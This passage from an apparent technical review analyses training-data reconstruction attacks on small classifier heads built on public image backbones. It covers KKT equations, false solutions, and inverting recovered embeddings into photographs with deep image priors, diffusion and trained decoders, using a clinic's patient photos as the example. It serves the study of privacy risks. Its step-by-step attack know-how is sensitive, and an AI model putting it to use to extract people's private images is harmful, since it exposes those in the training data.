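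Shen and colleagues note that even with a ratio above 1, meaning more equations than unknowns, the true examples may not be the only solution. Some of the equations are also redundant. If two neurons are active on the same examples, the incoming weights of one are a rescaled copy of the other's and add no information about the embeddings. The search also uses more candidates than there are training examples, which adds unknowns. With 500 candidates there are 500 × 769 = 384,500 unknowns, the same as the number of weights in a head with 500 hidden units.

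### Experiments with width, training-set size and longer vectors

Oz and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two-class heads trained on food photographs, using five widths and seven training-set sizes. The table gives the number of embeddings recovered for each width (rows) and training-set size (columns), at the same cosine-similarity threshold of 0.75 as before.

| Hidden units | 10 | 50 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
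|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 49 | 90 | 108 | 79 | 40 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 49 | 43 | 0 | 12 |
| 500 | 10 | 50 | 73 | 31 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 33 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attack generally recovered more embeddings from wider heads, and it recovered a smaller share of larger training sets. Beyond a certain training set size, even the number recovered fell. With the widest head, it recovered 108 embeddings from a training set of 300 but only 23 from a set of 2,000. The results are somewhat noisy. With 1,000 hidden units, for instance, the attack recovered nothing from 1,000 examples but 12 embeddings from 2,000.

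These trends fit the hypothesis, but the ratio can't be the whole explanation. The ratio is always 1 when a head has as many hidden units as training examples, yet the attack recovered 20 of 50 embeddings, 22 of 100, 13 of 500, none of 1,000 and 23 of 2,000. The recovered share fell from 40% for the smallest set to about 1% for the largest. A larger search may be harder to complete, or a smaller share of the examples may lie near the decision boundary. The number of candidates may matter too. If these runs also used 500 candidates, they fell short of the recommended 2n for every training set of 300 or more.

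Oz and colleagues chose the 0.75 threshold by comparing cosine similarity with structural similarity on small images reconstructed from a pixel-trained network. The two measures agreed well when cosine similarity was above 0.75, although the cut-off missed some images with good structural similarity. It is less certain that 0.75 marks an equally good match between two embeddings, so the counts are better for comparing heads than for judging how many people a given head exposes.

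Buzaglo and colleagues ran a similar grid of experiments on 32 by 32 images. Their networks with two hidden layers of 500 units each yielded 38 good reconstructions from 100 images and 43 from 300. The embedding heads with 500 hidden units yielded 73 from 100 and 31 from 300. Neither space gave more good reconstructions at both dataset sizes, and the networks, tasks and criteria all differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the space.

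Another test changed the length of the embedding. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and produces one output vector per patch, plus one for an extra position that summarises the whole image. Oz and colleagues normally use only the summary vector. In this test they appended the average of the other output vectors, as people sometimes do to give a classifier more information. This doubles a 768-number embedding to 1,536 numbers.

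Oz and colleagues thought the extra information might make reconstruction easier, but it made little difference on a head trained with DINO embeddings of food. The calculation above suggests the same, since doubling d increases the equations and unknowns in equal proportion. However, they judged this test by looking at the resulting pictures and do not regard it as exhaustive.

### Activation maximisation in both spaces

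Oz and colleagues ran activation maximisation, their name for the class-representative inversion described earlier, in both pixel space and embedding space. In the embedding version, the attacker adjusts a vector x to reduce the classification loss L(φ(x), y) for a chosen label y. From the many resulting vectors, the team picked those nearest to real training embeddings and turned them into images, as they did with the candidates from their own attack.

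In the image version, an untrained convolutional network g turns random noise z into an image, and the attacker changes the weights of g to minimise L(φ(F(g(z))), y). This favours images with natural-looking structure, compared with changing each pixel freely.

Both versions of activation maximisation did worse than the KKT attack, even though Oz and colleagues used the real training embeddings to select the embedding version's best results. They give no scores for the two versions, so we can't tell which space suits the method better. The objective both versions share is a more likely reason for their failure than the choice of space.

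Activation maximisation looks for vectors with a low classification loss, which score high for the chosen class and lie far from the decision boundary. The training examples that most influence the head's weights are the easiest to recover, but they lie close to the boundary, so the search moves away from them. In a head without biases, doubling a vector's length doubles its score. The attacker can therefore keep reducing the loss by making the vector longer, and nothing makes the search stop at a training example.

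In the two-neuron head from the previous section, the first training embedding is (4, 0), with a score of 1. The vector (4, 2) also scores 1, because the second coordinate has no effect on the first neuron and the second neuron stays inactive. Activation maximisation therefore ranks the two vectors equally, and it ranks (40, 0), which scores 10, above both. The KKT equation distinguishes (4, 0) from (4, 2). With the true multiplier of 0.25, (4, 2) implies incoming weights of (0.5, 0.25) for the first neuron, whose actual weights are (0.5, 0). The squared error is 0.0625, compared with zero for the true embedding.

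Haim and colleagues saw the same contrast with pixels. Activation maximisation converged to noisy or blurred pictures of a class, while the KKT attack on the same networks recovered individual training images. The KKT attack's advantage therefore doesn't depend on working with embeddings.

### Losing the range and the picture

Pixels have a known range. Haim and colleagues scale them to lie between −1 and 1 and add a penalty for any value z outside those limits:

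max(z − 1, 0) + max(−z − 1, 0).

The penalty is 0.3 for a value of 1.3 and zero for a value of 0.8. It requires no knowledge of the particular training set, but rules out every solution with impossible pixel values. It also limits a candidate's length, which matters because the equations alone often don't determine an embedding's length separately from its multiplier. Buzaglo and colleagues also use this bound and describe it as their only prior.

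Embedding coordinates can be positive or negative, and they have no fixed range as pixel values do. Oz and colleagues use no range penalty in their search, so more sets of vectors remain acceptable as solutions. *No Prior, No Leakage* contains theorems about how much prior knowledge, such as a known range, matters. A reconstructed vector with the wrong length can also spoil the later conversion into an image, unless the inversion method ignores length.

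Standardising the embeddings before training restores some of this knowledge. If Oz and colleagues standardise each coordinate separately, as is usual, every coordinate has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 across the training set. With 100 examples, the typical length of an embedding is then about 27.6, and every coordinate lies between −9.9 and 9.9.

These facts constrain the search less than a pixel range does. A limit of 9.9 excludes very little when most values lie within 2 or 3 of zero, and the typical length describes the training set as a whole rather than any one embedding. An attacker who recovers only the margin examples can't check whether the full set has the right mean and spread. Still, these facts give a sensible scale for starting the search and rejecting absurd candidates.

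The average and the standard deviation are part of the released head, so an attacker can use them to convert a candidate back to the backbone's original scale. The average also leaks a little information by itself. An attacker who knew the size of the training set and had 99 of its 100 embeddings could compute the last one by multiplying the average by 100 and subtracting the other 99.

A second advantage of pixels is that people can look at them. An attacker with thousands of candidate images can slowly sort through them by eye and discard the obvious noise, but can't judge a list of 768 numbers this way. Oz and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to turn a single vector into an image, so converting 25,000 candidates would take 12,500 hours, or about 17 months. They therefore cluster the candidates and convert only a few dozen.

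Some errors that are obvious in a picture are also invisible in a vector. In experiments by Iurada and colleagues, the reconstruction sometimes produced the negative of a training image, with light and dark reversed, because the equations for their ReLU network didn't determine the sign. Reversing the sign of every coordinate in a standardised embedding gives another plausible-looking list of numbers, still centred on zero.

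The table summarises the differences for a two-class head with 500 hidden units, no biases and 100 training examples.

| | Pixels | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per example | 150,528 | 768 |
| Weights in the head | 75,264,500 | 384,500 |
| Unknowns for the training set | 15,052,900 | 76,900 |
| Equations per unknown | 5 | 5 |
| Known limits on values | Fixed range | Approximate scale, if standardised |
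| Usual measure of a match | Structural similarity | Cosine similarity |
| Checking a candidate | Look at it | Convert it to an image first |

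## When the weights determine the training vectors

For heads with ReLU units, the KKT equations nearly always have more than one solution, so solving them does not by itself identify the embeddings a head was trained on. Haim and colleagues had no guarantee of a unique solution when they introduced the attack, and they could not fully explain why the search converged to real training examples. The danger to the clinic's patients depends on how far the other solutions lie from the real embeddings, and on whether the search ends at them.

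### Merging and splitting examples

*No Prior, No Leakage* gives two ways to turn one solution into another. Both use the fact that a ReLU unit is linear for as long as it stays on or stays off. Among all embeddings that activate the same neurons, the gradient has the form

∇φ(x, θ) = Ax + c,

with the same A and c throughout. The gradient at a weighted average of two such embeddings is therefore the weighted average of their gradients.

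Suppose two training embeddings x₁ and x₂ have the same label and activate the same neurons. Apart from the label, together they contribute λ₁(Ax₁ + c) + λ₂(Ax₂ + c) to condition 1. An attacker can merge them into a single vector

x* = (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

with multiplier λ₁ + λ₂, and the contribution stays exactly the same. For example, (4, 0) with multiplier 0.1 and (4, 2) with multiplier 0.3 merge into (4, 1.5) with multiplier 0.4. The merged vector satisfies the equation perfectly, but it belongs to nobody.

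Splitting reverses this. Take one embedding x with multiplier λ, a direction v and two distances t₁ and t₂. Replace x with

- x + t₁v, with multiplier λt₂ / (t₁ + t₂), and
- x − t₂v, with multiplier λt₁ / (t₁ + t₂).

The new multipliers add up to λ, and the two displacements cancel. The equation still holds as long as both new points activate the same neurons as x, which they do after a small enough step in any direction, unless x lies exactly where a neuron switches. An attacker also can't identify the real training vectors by looking for the solution with the fewest vectors, because merging can produce a smaller set.

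### Solutions arbitrarily far from the truth

The two points created by a split can move apart until one of them switches a neuron on or off. *No Prior, No Leakage* proves that, for heads with one hidden layer, they can move apart without limit if the training vectors don't span the whole space, so that some direction is perpendicular to all of them. Condition 1 makes each neuron's incoming weights a weighted sum of training vectors, so the weights are also perpendicular to that direction, and moving along it doesn't change any neuron's input. Every training example can therefore split into two points any distance apart, and for any distance, there is a solution whose vectors all lie farther than that from every training vector.

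The two-neuron head from earlier illustrates this if we add a third input that is zero in both training examples. The first example is now (4, 0, 0), with multiplier 0.25. Two false points, (4, 0, 100) and (4, 0, −100), can replace it, each with multiplier 0.125. Both activate only the first neuron, and their contributions to its weights add up to 0.5 × 0.25 × (4, 0, 0) = (0.5, 0, 0), as before. A million would work as well as 100. The head still outputs 1 for both false points, so they lie on the margin, and an attacker who knew the exact margin could not rule them out.

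Subtracting the average from 100 embeddings leaves them spanning at most 99 of the 768 dimensions, so at least 669 perpendicular directions remain. The theorem therefore applies to every head in the main experiments of Oz and colleagues. More generally, it applies to any centred training set of up to 768 embeddings. Of the training-set sizes they tried, only 1,000 and 2,000 exceeded that limit, and the attack recovered a far smaller share of those sets than of the small ones. So distant false solutions exist at the sizes where the attack worked best.

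Larger training sets may span the space but still be nearly flat in some directions. For these, *No Prior, No Leakage* guarantees that an example x can split by at least

minⱼ |wⱼ · x + bⱼ| / (γ Σᵢ λᵢ),

where bⱼ is neuron j's bias and γ limits how strongly the chosen direction overlaps with any training example. The flatter the data in that direction, the smaller γ is and the farther the false points can go.

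### Why the search can still find real embeddings

The theorem shows that distant solutions exist, but a search won't necessarily reach them. Oz and colleagues start their candidates at random positions close to zero. A short calculation suggests that this keeps the candidates near the span of the training embeddings (the set of all their weighted sums).

Let uᵢ be the part of candidate x̂ᵢ that is perpendicular to all the training embeddings. If the neurons' incoming weights have no such part, uᵢ has no influence on which neurons the candidate activates. It enters the squared error L only through the term

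E = Σⱼ ‖aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ uᵢ‖²,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if candidate i activates neuron j and 0 if it doesn't. (With the smoothed ReLU derivative, sᵢⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and the argument is the same.) When every uᵢ is zero, the gradient of E is zero as well, so a search that starts inside the span never leaves it. When the uᵢ are not zero, shrinking them all in proportion can only reduce E or leave it unchanged. Gradient descent with small steps therefore never increases their squared lengths, added up over all candidates. Large steps could overshoot.

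Oz and colleagues drew the starting spread σ evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half the runs use a value below 0.001. At σ = 0.001, the perpendicular parts of all 500 candidates start with a combined length of about 0.6, compared with about 27.6 for a typical standardised embedding. Even if one candidate ended up with all of that perpendicular length, it would lie almost entirely in the span. At σ = 1, the largest setting, each candidate starts with a perpendicular part of length about 26, nearly as long as an embedding.

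The calculation assumes that the neurons' weights lie in the span of the embeddings, and weight decay nearly ensures this. The training loss changes a neuron's incoming weights only by combinations of the embeddings. Any part of the weights perpendicular to the span comes from their random starting values, and weight decay shrinks it at every step. With the learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.08 that Oz and colleagues used, each step multiplies this part by 0.9992, so about 1/3,000 of it remains after 10,000 steps. With weight decay of 0.16, about one nine-millionth remains.

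Starting near zero acts as a prior that requires no knowledge of the photographs. An attacker could also enforce it afterwards by projecting every candidate onto the span of the neurons' incoming weights, which are public. Projection doesn't switch any neuron on or off, and it never increases the error. In the three-input example, it maps both false points back to (4, 0, 0).

Examples can still merge or split inside the span, but each neuron limits how far an example can split before a neuron switches on or off, so a wider head generally leaves less room. Oz and colleagues recovered more embeddings from wider heads, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove that the remaining false solutions are close to the truth. Comparing runs with different values of σ would test the explanation directly, but they pooled the candidates from all their runs and did not report such a comparison.

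### Searches that start far from the data

The experiments in *No Prior, No Leakage* varied how much the attacker knew about where the data lay. In the first, the team placed 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions and labelled them by the sign of their first coordinate. They trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on these points for 500,000 passes, until the training loss reached 10⁻⁷. They then started the attack from spheres of different radii and measured how close the five best candidates came to the training points.

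The farther the starting radius was from the true one, the farther the candidates ended up from the training vectors. The attack's objective still finished between 330 and 332 in every run, so an attacker who looked only at the objective would have had almost no way to pick out the good runs. The experiment shows that very different candidates can have similar errors, but not that the search reached the solutions in the theorem, which have an error of zero.

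The calculation about perpendicular parts may explain the result. Five hundred training points span at most 500 of the 784 dimensions, so a random starting point at radius 10 has a part perpendicular to that span of length about 6, six times the length of a training point. Once the candidates' perpendicular parts cancel one another, nothing in the search shrinks them to zero. An attacker who knew this would avoid the problem by starting close to zero.

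The second experiment used the small colour images and the three-layer network from the original pixel attack. The team shifted every pixel value by the same amount and ran the attack without penalising impossible values. With a shift of 0.5, the results vaguely resembled a few training images. With a shift of 5, far outside the normal range of pixel values, the attack failed completely. Many reconstructions looked like averages of several training images, as one would expect if the search had merged them.

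This experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team modified an existing network instead of training one on shifted images. They took the network that Haim and colleagues had trained on the original images and changed the first layer's biases so that its outputs for the shifted images would match its earlier outputs for the originals. They argued that training on the shifted images from suitably shifted initial weights would lead to the same network.

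The KKT equations cast doubt on this. In the original network, a neuron's incoming weights are a sum Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ over the training images, and its bias is Σᵢ cᵢ, where cᵢ combines the example's multiplier, its label and the effect of later layers. Adding a shift u to every image changes the first sum by u times the bias. The edited network keeps its old incoming weights, so unless the bias is zero, the shifted images don't satisfy the equation with the old multipliers. In general, no other multipliers will work either. The attack may therefore have failed partly because the shifted images didn't satisfy the equation, and not only because the attacker had a poor starting point. This matters because the paper also proposes a secret shift as a defence.

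### Does longer training help or hinder the attack?

A real head only approximately satisfies the KKT conditions. Let ε be the length of the difference between the two sides of condition 1. For a direction perpendicular to all the training embeddings, *No Prior, No Leakage* proves that an example can split by at least

minⱼ |wⱼ · x + bⱼ| / ε

while leaving the error within ε, provided the split doesn't change the predicted class. If the smallest neuron input is 0.5 in size, an ε of 0.1 guarantees a distance of 5, and an ε of 0.001 guarantees 500. In an imperfectly trained head, the neurons' weights still have a small part outside the span, so a candidate that moves far enough will eventually switch a neuron. Better convergence removes this obstacle.

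The paper concludes from the theorems that networks trained for longer are less vulnerable, but neither experiment varied the length of training. In the one head that Oz and colleagues tracked during training, reconstructions increased until about 2,000 steps, with no sign that continuing to 10,000 made the training data less vulnerable.

Both findings can be right, because training increases the number of distant solutions but also makes the equation more accurate for the real embeddings. With the learning rate and weight-decay settings that Oz and colleagues used, 20% to 45% of the random starting weights outside the span would remain after 1,000 steps, and 4% to 20% after 2,000. Reconstruction improved during the period when those weights would have been fading, although a single head can't establish the cause.

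Longer training probably helps a search that starts near zero, because the extra false solutions lie in directions the search hardly explores, but it could hinder a search that starts far away. On the existing evidence, a clinic has no good reason to rely on longer training as protection. Settling the question would require training heads for different lengths of time and attacking each from several starting distances.

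### Linear, quadratic and cubic units

Shen and colleagues asked which kinds of hidden unit would let the equations uniquely determine the training examples. They replaced ReLU with units that raise their input to a fixed power, because this makes the equations polynomial and easier to analyse.

With power 1, the whole network is linear. Every KKT equation then depends on the training data only through one weighted sum,

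Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ.

Any other set of examples with the same sum satisfies the equations equally well, however many hidden units the network has.

With power 2, the equations determine only the second moments,

Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

a table that records, for each pair of coordinates, the weighted sum of their products. This is more informative but still not enough. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal multipliers and the same label, have the same second moments as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). In fact, rotating the original pair by any angle leaves the table unchanged.

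Powers of 3 or more can separate these pairs. For example, the cubes of the first coordinates add up to 1 for the original pair and −0.296 for the rotated one. For power 3, the proof that the equations can determine the examples goes through four steps:

1. Define the function f(w) = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ (w · xᵢ)² xᵢ. The KKT equations give 3aⱼf(wⱼ) = wⱼ, so each neuron with a nonzero outgoing weight reveals the value of f at its own weight vector.
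2. Each coordinate of f is a quadratic polynomial, and enough different neurons determine all its coefficients.
3. From f, the attacker can compute two matrices in which the same examples appear with different weightings. Comparing the matrices reveals the direction of each margin example.
4. The theorem assumes that every example has length 1. This fixes the scale, and the attacker can then calculate the signed multipliers.

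Shen and colleagues describe the required width as moderate, but it grows quickly with the size of the input. A quadratic polynomial in 768 variables has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 coefficients, so step 2 needs at least that many neurons, whereas the heads in the transfer-learning experiments have 500 neurons.

The theorem's other conditions also exclude small training sets. Every neuron's weights lie in the span of the margin examples, so the neurons can determine f on the whole space only if those examples span it. Step 3 also requires the examples to be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. With 768-dimensional embeddings, both conditions hold only if there are exactly 768 margin examples.

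An attacker could get around this by restricting everything to the span, as in the projection described above. With r independent margin examples, f would then have r(r + 1)/2 coefficients per coordinate. A cubic head with 500 hidden units could supply enough values for at most 31 margin examples, which is realistic for a training set of 100. This extension follows from the structure of the proof and applies only to exact solutions.

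These guarantees don't cover ReLU heads, because ReLU is not a polynomial. An attack on a ReLU head still depends on different neurons responding to different subsets of the examples.

### Why linear probes resist

A linear network's weights determine only a weighted sum of the training vectors. The 768 weights of a two-class linear probe are that sum, so they give no further equations for separating its terms.

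A probe with weights (1, −1) satisfies all four KKT conditions for a positive example (1, 0) and a negative example (0, 1), both with multiplier 1. It also satisfies them for (101, 100) and (100, 101), because adding the same amount to both coordinates of both examples changes neither their difference nor their margins. The weights don't contain the information needed to choose between the pairs, so a better search would not help.

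Oz and colleagues suggested that reconstruction fails on a probe because it has few weights, but this is only part of the explanation. A head with 500 hidden units but no ReLU has the same 384,500 weights as theirs, yet its equations determine only one sum of the embeddings, a vector of 768 numbers. A ten-class probe has ten weight vectors and so gives up to ten sums, which is far too few to separate a hundred embeddings.

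This protection applies only to attacks that use the KKT equations of one trained probe. An attacker who has a second version of the probe, or the gradients from training, can use different equations.

### Proofs that reconstruction succeeds

A few theorems guarantee recovery under strict assumptions. According to *No Prior, No Leakage*, Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran proved in 2025 that a KKT-based attack works on shallow networks under conditions such as each input being a single number.

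Tansley and colleagues proved a result for inputs of any dimension and networks of finite width, whereas an earlier guarantee required infinite width. Their network's fixed random layer is nonlinear, so each input leaves a distinctive pattern in the trained weights after that layer.

The theorem assumes that all inputs have the same known length and lie at least a distance Δ apart, that every example noticeably influences the weights, and that the search finds the best possible solution. The hidden units must also have bounded outputs, as tanh and sigmoid units do, which rules out ReLU. Under these assumptions, if the network is wide enough, then with high probability every training example has a reconstructed example within Δ of it.

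The theorem requires a very large width. Suppose there are 100 embeddings of 768 numbers, each with the same influence on the weights, and the reconstructed coefficients have the same size as the true ones. With tanh units, the required width is more than 10¹⁴ times the square of a constant that depends on Δ. If the embeddings lie in a known 99-dimensional subspace, 99 can replace 768 in the formula, which lowers the required width roughly eightfold. This width is sufficient but not necessary, and experiments on such networks have succeeded at far smaller widths. The bound shows that reconstruction is possible in principle but is little help in identifying which real heads are at risk.

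### Heads trained with Adam or Muon

The equations so far describe ordinary gradient descent. Many people instead train with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, or with the newer Muon, which adjusts each layer's weight matrix as a whole. Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that these methods also lead to KKT points of a maximum-margin problem, but with a different measure of weight size for each method. Gradient descent keeps the sum of squared weights small relative to the margin. Adam does the same for the largest single weight, and Muon for the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector.

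Changing the measure changes condition 1. The weighted sum of gradients equals θ for gradient descent, but for Adam it equals a vector that is zero wherever a weight is smaller than the largest one. If a network had just two weights, 3 and 1, the sum would be (3, 1) under gradient descent and (3, 0) under Adam. If both weights were 3, the sum under Adam could be (3, 0), (1, 2) or any other pair of non-negative numbers adding up to 3, and an attacker couldn't tell which from the weights. An attacker who applied the usual equation to an Adam-trained network would be solving the wrong equation, and the correct one gives less information about the largest weights.

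The proofs assume smooth units (such as squared ReLU), a learning rate that falls over time, and weights whose direction converges. For ordinary ReLU, they need a further assumption about how the gradients settle, which appeared to fail in tests on two-layer networks. Gronich and Vardi nevertheless found the expected pattern when they trained networks on 2,048 handwritten digits, with both ordinary and squared ReLU. Adam produced larger margins than gradient descent by the largest-weight measure, and Muon produced the largest margins by its own measure. Gronich and Vardi leave open whether KKT attacks work on networks trained with Adam or Muon.

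For a clinic, the answer also depends on how weight decay is applied. If the penalty is part of the loss and Adam reaches a point where the total gradient is zero, the derivation from weight decay gives the same equation as for gradient descent, and the head may be just as exposed. AdamW, a common variant, applies weight decay separately from the loss. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that AdamW's limit points satisfy the KKT conditions for minimising the loss with a cap on the largest weight, so the usual equation need not hold there.

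## Turning a recovered vector back into an image

Suppose the attack on the clinic's head has gone well, and the attacker has a vector x̂ that points in nearly the same direction as one patient's embedding. To see the photograph, the attacker has to find an image whose embedding also points that way:

ŝ = the image s that maximises cos(F(s), x̂).

Because the backbone is public, the attacker can work out how a small change to each pixel affects this similarity, and could adjust the pixels step by step to increase it. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, point out that this usually produces an image that looks like noise, even when its embedding matches almost perfectly. An image has far more pixel values than its embedding has numbers, so many very different images have nearly the same embedding. The attacker needs a way to favour the ones that look like photographs over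 the ones that look like static.

### Searching with an untrained network

Oz and colleagues use a deep image prior, the same kind of untrained network g as in their activation-maximisation test, which favours natural-looking images over static. The search goes as follows:

1. Draw an array z of random numbers, the same size as an image, and keep it fixed.
2. Add fresh random noise to z and pass the sum through g, which outputs an image.
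3. Pass the image through the backbone F and compute the cosine similarity between its embedding and x̂.
4. Adjust the weights of g to increase the similarity, then return to step 2.

The search runs for 20,000 steps. The added noise has a variance of 10 for the first 10,000 steps, 2 for the next 5,000 and 0.5 for the last 5,000. Since z has a variance of 1, the noise is much larger than z at first, which probably makes g produce coarse shapes before it adds detail. The search takes 30 minutes per vector on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or roughly 0.09 seconds per step.

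Oz and colleagues adapted this method from work by Tumanyan and co-authors on transferring visual style between images. That work showed that DINO's summary vector retains much of an image's appearance.

Fort and Whitaker found a quicker way to avoid static. They write the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and adjust all the layers together. At each step they use 32 random variations of the image, shifted by up to 56 pixels and with noise added, so a pattern that works only in one exact position helps little. The search takes 100 steps and a few seconds. They usually match three CLIP models at once. Someone attacking a head has the embedding from only one backbone, but they report that a single model is enough.

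### The wrong length

Tumanyan and co-authors minimised the squared error ‖F(s) − x̂‖² instead of maximising cosine similarity. This works when the target is a true embedding, but vectors recovered from a head often have the wrong length.

Suppose the true embedding has length 1 and the recovered vector has exactly the right direction but a tenth of the length. The original photograph then has a squared error of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. An unrelated image whose embedding has length 0.5 and is perpendicular to the recovered vector has an error of 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26, so a search that minimizes squared error would choose the unrelated image. Cosine similarity is 1 for the photograph and 0 for the unrelated image, whatever the length of the recovered vector.

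Oz and colleagues showed the problem by multiplying true DINO embeddings by 1/10, 1/2, 2 and 10 before inverting them with squared error. The resulting images differed greatly from those at the correct scale, and some were hard to recognise. Switching to cosine similarity solved this without making the images noticeably worse.

The switch doesn't remove the problem entirely if the clinic standardised its embeddings. The recovered vector is then an estimate of (F(s) − average) / standard deviation, and converting it back to the backbone's scale means adding the average. For example, if the average is (3, 0), the standard deviation is 1 and the true standardised embedding is (0, 2), the original embedding is (3, 2). If the attack recovers (0, 1), its direction is correct, but adding the average gives (3, 1), which is about 15 degrees away from (3, 2). The attacker can avoid this by standardising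 each trial image's embedding with the average and standard deviation stored in the head, then comparing its direction with that of the recovered vector.

### A diffusion decoder for CLIP

The deep image prior gave poor results on CLIP embeddings. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) had similar trouble in *Readout Representation* when they used one to invert intermediate layers of CLIP. The search was unstable and often ended in an image of a single flat colour. Yet Fort and Whitaker recovered the main content and style of photographs from CLIP embeddings of 512 numbers without a trained generator. The embeddings evidently contain enough information for a recognisable picture, so the difficulty probably lies in how the search with a deep image prior behaves on CLIP.

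Oz and colleagues used a public unCLIP diffusion model. The model learned what photographs look like from a large collection of pictures. To generate an image, it starts from noise and removes it in stages, guided by a CLIP embedding. *TrustCLIP* (2026) suggests that this combination works well because CLIP and the diffusion models both learn from images paired with text, so their internal representations are compatible.

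A diffusion decoder takes the embedding as input, so the vector's length matters again. Oz and colleagues rescaled each recovered vector to the length of the training embedding it most resembled. A real attacker could not do this, so their CLIP pictures show what the attack could achieve with some information from the training set. They suggest using general statistics of the training set instead, but did not test this. Standardisation may already provide such a statistic, because an attacker could rescale every candidate to the typical length of a standardised embedding before converting it back to CLIP's scale. This would be only approximate, because individual embeddings vary in length.

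### How much error each stage adds

A poor final image could mean that the attack recovered the wrong vector or that the inversion failed. To tell these apart, Oz and colleagues compare three images: the original photograph, an inversion of its true embedding, and an inversion of the recovered embedding. The true embedding contains no error from the attack on the head, so any difference between the original and the inversion of its true embedding comes from the backbone and the inversion. The difference between the two inverted images shows how much the error in the recovered vector affects the final image.

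In some cases the two inverted images looked more like each other than like the photograph. Oz and colleagues take this as a hint that inversion is the harder stage. It is only a hint, because they judged the pictures by eye, and two images from the same inversion method will share its faults. They also inverted only the 40 candidates closest to real training embeddings, which keeps the error from the attack on the head small.

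The comparison also does not show why inverting a true embedding falls short. The backbone may have discarded the missing detail, which only outside knowledge could then supply, or the search may have stopped before finding the best image. The final cosine similarity would help distinguish the two. If the inverted image's embedding matches the true one almost perfectly but the image still looks different from the photograph, a longer search will not help.

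Onoo and colleagues provide some evidence on how accurate a recovered vector needs to be. They added random noise to the features of 64 photographs, inverted the noisy features, and recorded how much noise each layer tolerated before the reconstructed image changed noticeably. They measured the noise by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the clean and noisy features. In the convolutional network VGG19, the limit was about 0.8 for early layers but averaged only 0.11 for the deepest group of layers.

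Oz and colleagues count a cosine similarity of 0.75 as a good match, which is a distance of 0.25 for vectors centred on zero. An error of that size would be harmless in VGG19's early layers but too large in its deepest ones. Those layers still contain about 100,000 numbers at the usual image size, so a vector of 768 numbers probably has even less redundancy to absorb errors. The errors in a recovered vector are also structured rather than random. If the attack has merged two training embeddings, inversion may produce a clean image that mixes features of both.

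### Differences between backbones

In Oz and colleagues' experiments, DINO and ViT gave the best images. DINOv2 was harder to invert, and its images were worse. With CLIP, the diffusion decoder always produced a natural-looking picture, but as the match got worse, the picture came to share only its general subject with the training image. Convolutional backbones such as VGG were harder to invert than transformers, and the team left them to future work.

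Onoo and colleagues inverted VGG19's early and middle layers almost perfectly, which suggests that convolution itself isn't the obstacle. Inversion seems to get harder with depth, and a classifier built on a convolutional backbone normally uses the backbone's deepest features.

*Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) describes more precisely what is lost when DINOv2 vectors are inverted. It inverted true DINOv2 summary vectors with a deep image prior and the same noise schedule. The resulting images had the right textures and subject matter but not the right layout. For a photograph of a dog, the inversion recovered neither the dog's pose nor its position. The paper suggests that this happens because training makes the summary vector insensitive to cropping, mirroring and changes of colour. That plausibly explains the lost layout, but the original DINO was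 also trained on cropped and recoloured images, so it doesn't explain why DINO inverts better than DINOv2.

### Decoders trained in advance

An attacker can avoid the long search by training a decoder, a network that takes an embedding and outputs an image in one pass or a few. The training data needs no manual labeling, because the attacker can run any public pictures through the backbone and pair each one with its embedding. The same decoder works against every head that uses that backbone. The method also works on backbones available only through an online interface, since the attacker needs the embeddings but not the backbone's weights.

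Yang and colleagues report that in older research on small networks, a search typically took about 6 seconds per image and a trained decoder took 5 milliseconds. Modern diffusion-style decoders are slower than these older ones but still far quicker than the deep image prior. The decoder in *Adapting Self-Supervised Representations as a Latent Space for Efficient Generation* (Gui, Schusterbauer and colleagues, 2025) takes about 0.95 seconds per image, so an attacker could convert 25,000 candidates in under seven hours, compared with about 17 months using the deep image prior. Training it took a lot of computation, a million steps on eight H100 processors, but the attacker would have to do this only once.

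Decoders can fail on images unlike those they were trained on. In *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, a decoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, kept the shapes in place but shifted the colours when it reconstructed computer-drawn scenes of a robot task. Close-up photographs of skin are also unusual for such a decoder, and colour matters in judging a lesion, so an attacker would do better to include public photographs of skin in the decoder's training data.

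Imperfect vectors cause a related problem. Yang and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct a face from a classifier's prediction scores. A decoder trained on all the scores did badly when given only the largest fifth of them, and training on similarly shortened sets fixed this. By analogy, someone attacking a head could add errors to the training embeddings so that the decoder learns to reconstruct images from poorly recovered vectors.

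Several measurements from 2025 and 2026 show how well a decoder can reconstruct images from true DINOv2 and DINOv3 features. Most come from research on reducing the computing time of image generation, not from research on privacy attacks. The measurements use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures pixel-by-pixel agreement in decibels. A PSNR of 20 dB means a typical error of 10% of the brightness range, and 40 dB means 1%.

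Gui and colleagues' experiment is closest to the clinic's case because their decoder received only the 768-number summary vector from an unmodified DINOv2. Its reconstructions scored 12.59 dB, a typical error of about 23%. Reconstructions from a register vector, an extra DINOv2 output that also describes the whole image, scored slightly higher.

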